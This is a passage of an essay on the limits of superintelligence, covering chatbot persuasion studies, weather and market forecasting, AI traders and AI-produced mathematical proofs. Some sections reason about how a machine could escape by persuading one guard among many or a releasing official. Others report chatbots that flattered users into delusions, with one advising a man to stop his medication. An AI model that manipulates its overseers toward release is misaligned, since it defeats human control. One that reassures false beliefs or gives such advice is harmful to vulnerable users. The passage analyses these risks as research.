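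Tailoring arguments to the individual added just 0.4 points on average. This conflicts with an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also from 2025, in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal data such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without the data, it did no better than they did. The first study was much larger, so such basic facts probably don't matter a great deal. But neither team gave a model months of someone's private conversations, which would reveal far more about what that person wants and fears.

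Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use storytelling or moral appeals. With the facts instruction they moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points. Chen and colleagues tried the same kind of instruction on newer models and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

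Models that made more claims also made more false ones. About 81 percent of all the claims were accurate, but telling GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 percent to 62 percent. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones. Lying did not seem to help in itself. When the researchers told a model to invent facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

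The participants in the debater study were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had made things up. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people are good at deciding whom and what to believe. People may be better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they know than at checking unfamiliar statistics from a stranger.

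Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by 26.5. These effects are very large for a conversation of about nine minutes, but they fall well short of control over what people believe.

### An average and a chosen person

The average shift of 13 points includes people who did not move at all and people who changed sides. Among participants in the debater study who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people.

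This result would be excellent for a campaign, but a machine that needed one particular official to release it would fail about half the time, even if the official cared no more about the decision than these participants did. A failed attempt might also alert others. If three officials had to agree and each decided independently, the machine would succeed only about 11 percent of the time.

A machine is much more likely to succeed if it needs to persuade only one of many people. With a 1 percent chance of persuading each guard, it would have a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one of 100. It could therefore escape even though it would probably fail to persuade any particular guard.

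A small average shift can decide a close election, but voters first have to talk to the chatbot. In two recent cases, about 1 percent of the people contacted did. In 2025 Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a bot. It reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied.

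Taylor won easily, and the group did not report how many votes the chatbot had changed. If it persuaded 5 percent of those who replied, the rate that Chen and colleagues assume in their estimates, it gained about 500 votes. They estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in a survey, and that advertisements would work only 1 percent as well in real life as in a survey.

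Campaigns also have to worry about what a chatbot might say. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a company that texts voters for progressive campaigns, says the risks outweigh the benefits because a chatbot might give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

People also seem harder to persuade about candidates when political loyalties are strong. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran during the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots seemed most effective with people who opposed the candidate being promoted. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points out of 100, while the shifts among opponents in Canada and Poland were about 10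 points.

### Months of conversation

A machine that people already consult every day would not have to pay for their attention. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and the effects of repeated conversations might add up. In the 2025 study of 19 models, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If each conversation added 13 points and 40 percent of the total survived each month, one conversation a month would eventually move opinions about 22 points from where they started, measured just after each conversation. One conversation a week would move them more than 60 points.

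The weekly figure is probably much too high, because people who have heard the best arguments several times have little left to learn from them. They also have time to check what the machine tells them against other sources and notice its mistakes. But they may come to trust it as they would a friend. The debater study can't show which effect is stronger, because it measured only the results of single conversations between strangers.

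Contact on this scale would give considerable influence to whoever controls the most popular system. Even if the effect on each user was small, a company that made its chatbot lean slightly towards one party could shift many more opinions than a campaign that pays for each conversation. If several popular systems leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out.

Some people have changed far more than the average participant in any of these experiments. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing it to another chatbot,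 Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false. The newspaper had earlier reported on Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who became convinced that he was living in a false reality. On ChatGPT's advice, he stopped taking his medication and cut himself off from friends and family.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT made delusional.

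Experiments of the usual size could easily miss people as susceptible as Brooks and Torres. If one person in 10,000 would come to believe almost anything after weeks of conversation, there would be 80,000 such people among 800 million users, but fewer than one on average in a group of 6,923, the size of the debater study. Nobody in that study talked to the AI for weeks, either.

These cases are weaker evidence that a machine could make a particular person believe a particular thing. ChatGPT mostly praised and elaborated ideas that had come up in conversation, and there is no sign that it was following a plan. People are easier to push further in a direction they are already going, as with the petitions. A machine with a definite aim would have to find users already leaning the right way, although with hundreds of millions to choose from, it might well find some.

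### Is there a ceiling?

If there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, better models should eventually stop persuading them any further, even with repeated conversations and plenty of time. Some of the results suggest such a limit. A tenfold increase in computing power added less than 2 points, and personal data added less than half a point. The strategies for getting people to sign petitions all worked about equally well, raising the share who signed by 16 to 24 percentage points.

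However, human persuaders also seemed to be near a limit. Tournament winners, canvassers and champion debaters all moved opinions by between 7 and 10 points, and coaching made no clear difference to the debaters. AI then moved people much further in a quarter of an hour simply by writing more, which someone who had seen only the human results might not have expected. If current chatbots level off, a different kind of persuader might pass them, as they passed humans.

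The best evidence against a nearby limit on persuasion would be an AI that beat coached debaters while writing as briefly and slowly as they do, because it would have to win with better arguments rather than more of them. It would also be evidence if people's views kept shifting further in the AI's direction with each month of conversation, or if an AI could regularly persuade people to make large sacrifices.

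Researchers could also repeat Yudkowsky's game with real AI systems, hundreds of randomly chosen gatekeepers, serious money and published transcripts. If nearly all the gatekeepers gave in to the best models, it would be reasonable to believe that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone to do at least some things against their interests. If the share levelled off at 30 percent while the models kept improving in other ways, most people could probably hold out for two hours, though perhaps not for a year. Ethics committees would not approve a year-long attempt to persuade volunteers to ruin their lives, so evidence about the most extreme claims will probably keep coming from cases like Brooks's.

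## Could it predict the future and beat the markets?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew where everything in the universe was and every force acting on it. If it could also analyse all this, it would know the future and the past with certainty. People who expect a superintelligence to outguess every market have something close to this intellect in mind. A real machine would have to rely on instruments and finite computers, and Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to it.

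| Limit | What it means for a forecaster |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light, and computing takes time and energy |
| Real time | If nobody can simulate an economy or an organism precisely enough, the forecaster has to wait and watch |
| Physical manipulation | Building anything, including better instruments, takes time and materials |
| Ignorance and measurement | Knowledge is incomplete, and every measurement has finite precision |
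| Computational complexity | Some problems take impossibly long to solve exactly |
| Logic | No method can settle every question, such as whether any given program will ever stop |

Genewein and colleagues warn that we can seldom use these limits to work out whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Complexity is one example. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10^79 routes to choose from, nearly as many as there are atoms in the visible universe, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, using methods that rule out most routes without checking them. For forecasting, the limits on measurement are usually harder to get around than complexity.

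### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at size *e* and makes the forecast useless at size *E*, the forecast is useful for 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Suppose someone measures the starting conditions a million times more precisely. A million is about 2^20, so the error needs 20 more doublings to reach the same size, and the forecast lasts 40 days longer. The next 40 days would take another millionfold improvement. Extending the forecast by a year would take an improvement by a factor of about 10^55.

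Heninger and Johnson conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that measuring a chaotic system more precisely brings only logarithmic returns in how far ahead we can predict it. They add that quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurement, so the returns eventually stop. If we measured positions to the width of an atom and could tolerate an error of 100 kilometres, the error could double about 50 times before reaching that limit, which would take about 100 days.

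The weather is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids can be predicted only up to a fixed time ahead, which no improvement in measurement can extend. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, errors in its clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Measuring each finer level of detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the level before.

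Palmer's example is a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and so on. Even after infinitely many halvings the total is only

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 days

In ordinary chaotic systems, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so there is no final limit on how far ahead one can predict. For the atmosphere, however, *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists published estimates of a limit that range from 7 to 15 days. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether such a limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations. The 2026 proofs that these equations can break down answer a related question, but they don't establish whether the equations imply a limit on prediction.

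In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) dispute the two-week limit. They worked backwards from the known weather of 2020 through GraphCast, an AI weather model, to find the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts. Adjusting the starting conditions this way cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But finding the adjustments required knowing the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. In a second AI model, the same adjustments cut the error by 21 percent at most, which suggests many of them corrected for GraphCast's own errors.

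AI weather models may also be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's limit, because a long forecast from a model without the butterfly effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors don't grow explosively in AI models, though they do in models based on physics. The AI models learn from data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so they pick up the usual effect of these motions on large weather systems but not their rapidly growing errors. When the researchers ran the model Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, tiny errors grew much more realistically, and the useful range of its forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

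The same work gives a reason for caution about claims that something is impossible. According to an older estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed a method that matches the whole atmosphere to an earlier state of it. Current AI models need only about 40 years of records because they use a different method.

### Hurricanes

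Hurricane forecasts show how much a better predictor can gain within such limits. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models. Its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go, from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Forecasters had already cut their errors in these forecasts at one to three days by about 75 percent over two decades, mostly without AI.

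DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30 percent lower than the center's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

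The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day is very valuable to a city that has to evacuate, but large errors remain. The official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were off by an average of 162 nautical miles. An error 30 percent smaller would be about 113 nautical miles, or 210 kilometres, enough to put a storm over the wrong city. DeepMind's model was also no better than the center at forecasting wind strength in 2026, and its predicted tracks varied more from one run to the next.

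But an intelligent agent does not always need a forecast. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that a good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long either, and instead keeps the ball where they can control it with the flippers. A city can build a flood barrier without knowing which year the flood will come. One reader added that tiny pushes can steer a chaotic system, since small causes have large effects in it. Others replied that the steering has to be continuous and that a rival's pushes can undo it.

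### Individual lives

Social scientists have tested how well anyone can predict a person's life. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades and material hardship. They had data on more than 4,000 families, going back to the child's birth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts 160 submitted models, all of which did poorly.

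The best models reached an *R*² of about 0.2 for several outcomes, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. At 0.2, the squared errors are 20 percent smaller than with that guess, so the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller. A simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best models.

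The competition covered only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast, and trained up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026). Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more predictable than others. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex models usually did little better than a very simple procedure.

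Missing information is part of the problem. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) uses interviews with 40 of the families to separate two sources of error. Learning error arises when there are too few cases to find the patterns, and a better method might reduce it. Irreducible error remains whatever the method, because the data leave out something that mattered, such as an event after the last interview. More intelligence would not help with irreducible error unless it also brought better data.

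*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in the Netherlands that had far more data. In it, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child in the next three years. Some teams could use government registers covering the whole population, and others a survey of 1,382 people. Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. A perfect score is 1.

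The best model scored 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because more people in the survey had children, but the registers did not give better predictions even when both models predicted outcomes for the same people. The survey had asked people whether they wanted children, and a formula that used only those answers scored 0.64. A language model and another advanced network did slightly worse on the registers than an older method, and adding register data hardly helped beyond about 100,000 people.

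Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any predictor could reach. Conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure all depend partly on chance, and in their simulations these three alone limited the score to between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers. Predictions could therefore still improve before reaching that limit. The limit could also rise, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, and medical tests could reveal some of them. In both cases the improvement would depend at least as much on the machine's access to data about people as on how well it reasoned.

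### World events

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting elections, wars and economic figures. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with them on a test called ForecastBench. The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens scores 0.04, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

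AI caught up with superforecasters faster than the Forecasting Research Institute expected. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from earlier in 2026, put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity in November 2026. By July several systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

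Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made forecasts for this test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute makes the same point about its own results. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

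A live contest avoids that problem. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month competition with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world, and the cup does not test forecasts over several years.

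If a machine matched the best human forecasters, we still wouldn't know how far it could surpass them. Even a forecaster who knew the true chance of every event would not get a perfect score of zero. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening, the best possible average score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Superforecasters score about 0.085 on ForecastBench's adjusted scale, and nobody knows how much of that error is avoidable.

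The economist and computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks that people may already be near the limit of how well anything can predict the future. In a 2010 study that he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports results and 6 percent for films' box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict, since leagues try to keep teams evenly matched to attract viewers. Forecasters have already done much better on world politics than Reeves's figures suggest. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 percent, which seems reasonable, though he admits that his estimates of how far are rough guesses.

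When the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. This weakness matters more for power than their rank in a forecasting contest, because a machine choosing a plan has to know what would happen if it carried the plan out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in November 2026 experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but expected steady improvement.

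### Why prices are hard to predict

Publishing a better price forecast changes the price, whereas a better hurricane forecast doesn't change the hurricane's course. Suppose everyone learns that a share costing $100 today will cost $110 tomorrow. Nobody will sell it for $100, so buyers will offer more until the price reaches almost $110 today, and the forecast will no longer be useful. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970, prices already reflect the available information in this way. Investors can still earn the normal reward for taking risks, but they can't expect to earn more than that, called an excess return, from information that others already have.

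However, markets can't be perfectly efficient. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything research could uncover, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices couldn't come to reflect its findings. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

Cheaper research by AI therefore makes prices more accurate and leaves less profit for the next trader, including one that uses AI. If research costs $1 million a year and a fund invests $100 million, the fund needs an excess return of 1 percent a year to cover the cost. If AI does the same research for $10,000, rival funds can keep trading until the excess return falls to 0.01 percent.

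ForecastBench offers some evidence that market prices are hard to improve on. For questions from prediction markets, it gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the test in August 2026. Of those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An AI that copied the market price could therefore look like an excellent forecaster without making any money.

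Other results are mixed. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that leading models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters added some in the one human round with published data. Vaticinus is a little-known firm, so this result needs confirmation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Combining its forecasts with the price still gave better results than the price alone, so a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still add information that the price lacks.

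### How small edges add up

A trader doesn't need to be right very often. Robert Mercer, who helped run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly said that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time and that this was enough to make billions.

Suppose a trader makes bets that each win or lose $1. If 50.75 percent of them win, the average profit is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = $0.015 a bet. Investors call this 0.015 the trader's skill, or information coefficient, which is the correlation between the forecasts and the results. The standard deviation of a single bet is almost exactly $1, so the result of any one bet is almost entirely luck.

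Over 10,000 independent bets the expected profit grows to $150. Luck grows more slowly, because wins and losses partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 = 100 times that of one bet, or $100. The ratio of the two is 1.5. Investors call this the information ratio when they measure it over a year, and the general rule is

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets)

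With an information ratio of 1.5, the trader would lose money in only about 7 percent of years. With the same skill but only 100 bets a year, the ratio would be 0.15 and the trader would lose money in about 44 percent of years. Very few investors maintain a ratio near 1.5 for long.

This result depends heavily on the bets being independent. Suppose each pair of bets has a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because they all lose a little when investors panic. Then 10,000 bets are equivalent to only about 99 independent ones, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.15. A machine that could make a billion trades a year would not gain much from the extra trades if they were all versions of the same idea.

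### Medallion and the cost of size

Buying a lot of an asset pushes its price up, and selling a lot pushes it down. Traders commonly find that this price impact grows with roughly the square root of the amount they trade. Suppose a trader finds shares that are 0.3 percent too cheap, and buying $1 million of them raises the price by 0.1 percent.

| Amount traded | Price impact | Gain after impact | Profit |
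|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| $4 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | $4,000 |
| $9 million | 0.3% | 0% | $0 |
| $16 million | 0.4% | −0.1% | −$16,000 |

The trader can make at most $4,000, however much money is available. For a better forecaster, profit would grow faster than the edge. If the trader could find shares that were 0.6 percent too cheap, which is twice the edge, the best amount to invest would be $16 million and the profit would be $32,000, eight times as much. But pricing errors that large are rarer, and rivals are looking for them too.

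Renaissance's Medallion fund is the most successful known example of this kind of trading. The mathematician Jim Simons built the firm by hiring scientists to look for patterns in prices. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman reports that Medallion returned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39 percent after fees. Luck is not a believable explanation for three decades of such returns, even though somebody among thousands of fund managers will always have a lucky decade.

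Medallion could not keep growing at that rate. If $100 million had compounded at the fund's returns before fees for those 31 years, it would have become about $400 trillion, roughly as much as all the world's households owned. Instead, Renaissance bought out its outside investors, limited the fund to about $10 billion and paid out most of the profits. It offered the public other funds, which held more money and traded more slowly. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent, while the largest of these other funds lost about a fifth. The firm's skill evidently did not carry over to larger and slower bets.

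### Clever investors

Intelligence does help ordinary investors. In 2012 Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa compared Finnish men's trading records with their military test scores. Men with high scores picked better shares, timed their purchases better and paid less to trade. They were also less prone to the common mistake of selling shares that have risen and keeping ones that have fallen. But the comparison was with lower-scoring investors, who are much easier to beat than professional funds.

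Isaac Newton did badly in the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when shares in a British trading company rose about eightfold and then collapsed. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reconstructed his trades from surviving records and found that Newton held shares early, sold many of them at a large profit, and then bought back in at much higher prices shortly before the crash. His family later put his loss at £20,000, a fortune at the time, though he still died rich. One man's investments prove little about intelligence in general, but they show that someone can make a good judgement about a bubble and then abandon it as the price keeps rising.

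The failure of Long-Term Capital Management, an American fund, is more relevant to machines. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund looked for pairs of similar investments with slightly different prices and bet that the prices would come together. Each gap was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own money and $125 billion of assets, so a fall of less than 4 percent in the value of those assets would wipe it out. After Russia defaulted on its debt that August, many of the gaps widened at once. The fund lost most of its money within weeks, and 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

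Many of the gaps later closed, as the partners had expected, but they had been wrong about what would happen in the meantime. Even someone with a real edge can be ruined by betting too much. A gambler who wins 50.75 percent of even-money bets will grow richest in the long run by staking 1.5 percent of his money each time. If he regularly stakes more than about 3 percent, he will eventually lose nearly everything.

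### Live tests of AI traders

Researchers can't easily test a language model on old prices, because its training data may include what happened next. A fair test has to use prices that nobody knows yet. The company Nof1 ran such a test, called Alpha Arena, from 17 October to 3 November 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies and let them borrow to make larger bets.

| Model | Return after 17 days |
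|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The price of Bitcoin hardly changed over the same period, so someone who held it would have beaten four of the six models. On average the models lost 28 percent. Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill, because if all six models had been equally good and luck alone had spread their results this widely, the best would still have been expected to gain about 16 percent. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may trade better.

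Seventeen days is far too short to detect a realistic amount of skill. A common standard requires a result at least two standard deviations better than luck alone would produce. Reaching it takes (2 / information ratio)² years, which is about 1.8 years for a trader with a ratio of 1.5 and 16 years for one with a respectable 0.5. To meet that standard in 17 days, a trader would need a ratio above 9.

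In 2026 some AI forecasters made money on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The company FutureSearch started in June with $100,000 and was up 6 percent by early September, according to Hindustan Times. That is a good result, since cash would have earned perhaps 1 percent in that time, but three months is a short test.

A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, multiplying the money about 55,000 times. With fair bets and no skill, the chance of doing this is at most 1 in 55,000. Millions of Americans use prediction markets, and if a million of them had each tried it, about 18 could have succeeded by luck. Few people gamble so persistently, so skill probably played a part, although we heard about this account because it did so well. The same method could not turn $35 million into $1.94 trillion, because the other bettors don't have that much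 to lose.

There is less evidence from the stock market, where the competition is stronger. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported a founder's claim to have beaten the market by 25 percent with a market-neutral portfolio, one whose value should not depend on whether shares in general rise or fall. Alexander noted that this could be luck. Hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and funds that find a profitable use for them have good reason to keep it secret. Published tests may therefore understate what AI traders can do, and people selling forecasts probably exaggerate it.

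### Profit without foresight

A trader can earn an excess return while knowing very little about where any price will go. Suppose a share index rises or falls by 0.7 percent every trading day. Before costs, someone who always knew the direction could multiply their money almost sixfold in a year, while someone who was right 50.75 percent of the time would gain about 2.6 percent. Renaissance grew rich with something like the second trader's small edge, by spreading it over a huge number of trades and borrowing to make them larger.

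A superintelligence that entered today's markets ahead of its rivals could probably earn excess returns too, perhaps larger ones than Medallion's, because it could read more and notice more patterns. Those returns would make it rich, which is all that Bostrom's argument about economic power requires. Predicting next year's oil price would be harder, because the price depends on wars, elections and storms, and on what other traders, many of them using AI, will believe by then.

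The machine would be better at predicting events that it caused itself. If it invented a valuable drug, it would know before anyone else that the manufacturer's shares were likely to rise. But it would be profiting from its ability to invent drugs, and would not need to be good at predicting markets.

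## Could it invent by thinking alone?

How soon a superintelligence could invent a valuable drug depends on how much of invention is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for inventing by thinking alone in a 2008 short story. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second, and after about six weeks they have sent a grid of four million bits. Then they stop for ten years. Almost the whole world studies the grid, and physicists work out that it probably shows objects in a universe with five dimensions. From later grids, people learn the physics of that universe and the psychology of the senders, who seem to be running our universe as a simulation. Eventually people trick someone in the other universe into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines.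 By then, half a billion years have passed on Earth since the two sides began to talk, but only three days have passed for the senders.

The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though it might not believe it yet. He accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from data, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But 30 bits used perfectly would pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and a photograph contains millions of bits. Many of those are redundant or irrelevant to gravity, but people probably don't come close to fully using the rest.

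Kevin Kelly, who also denies that intelligence is a single quantity, calls the belief that thinking is enough "thinkism." In a 2008 post on The Technium, he argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because scientists haven't collected the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but Kelly later added that they can run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and someone then has to check whether the missing part mattered. He agrees that a superintelligence would speed up science, but he doesn't expect a flood of discoveries in its first days or even its first year.

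### Where thinking has been enough

Some famous scientific discoveries came largely from reasoning, but they also depended on observation. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, relying on decades of other people's observations. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that spot on his first night of looking. Einstein reached general relativity in 1915 largely by reasoning about falling and acceleration, and he used measurements of Mercury's orbit to check it. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but finding it took a more powerful collider and did not happen until 2012.

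Mathematics needs no observations, and in 2026 AI systems solved some of its most famous problems.

| Problem | System | Scale | Computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | 88 hours | Took another 17 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis | An internal version of Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | About six weeks, 17 million lines of code | Several independent programs, within a day |
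| Four-dimensional spheres | An unreleased OpenAI model | Six papers, about 465 pages | Covers the central result |

The Navier–Stokes result concerns an idealised fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex in such a fluid that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time, though its energy stays finite. Real fluids can't do this because they are made of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical use.

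OpenAI's staff directed the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that such a breakdown can happen and others to prove that it can't. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without friction. The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. It also reports that the proof relied heavily on a method by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but they had to apply a force to the fluid that was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize.

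The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. Mathematicians can estimate very well how many primes there are below any given number, even though primes look scattered. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which for a trillion is a million.

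In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the line of attack by combining two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then far outpaced him. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found mostly familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but his first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different. People who think AI only recombines what it has read could point to the earlier proof.

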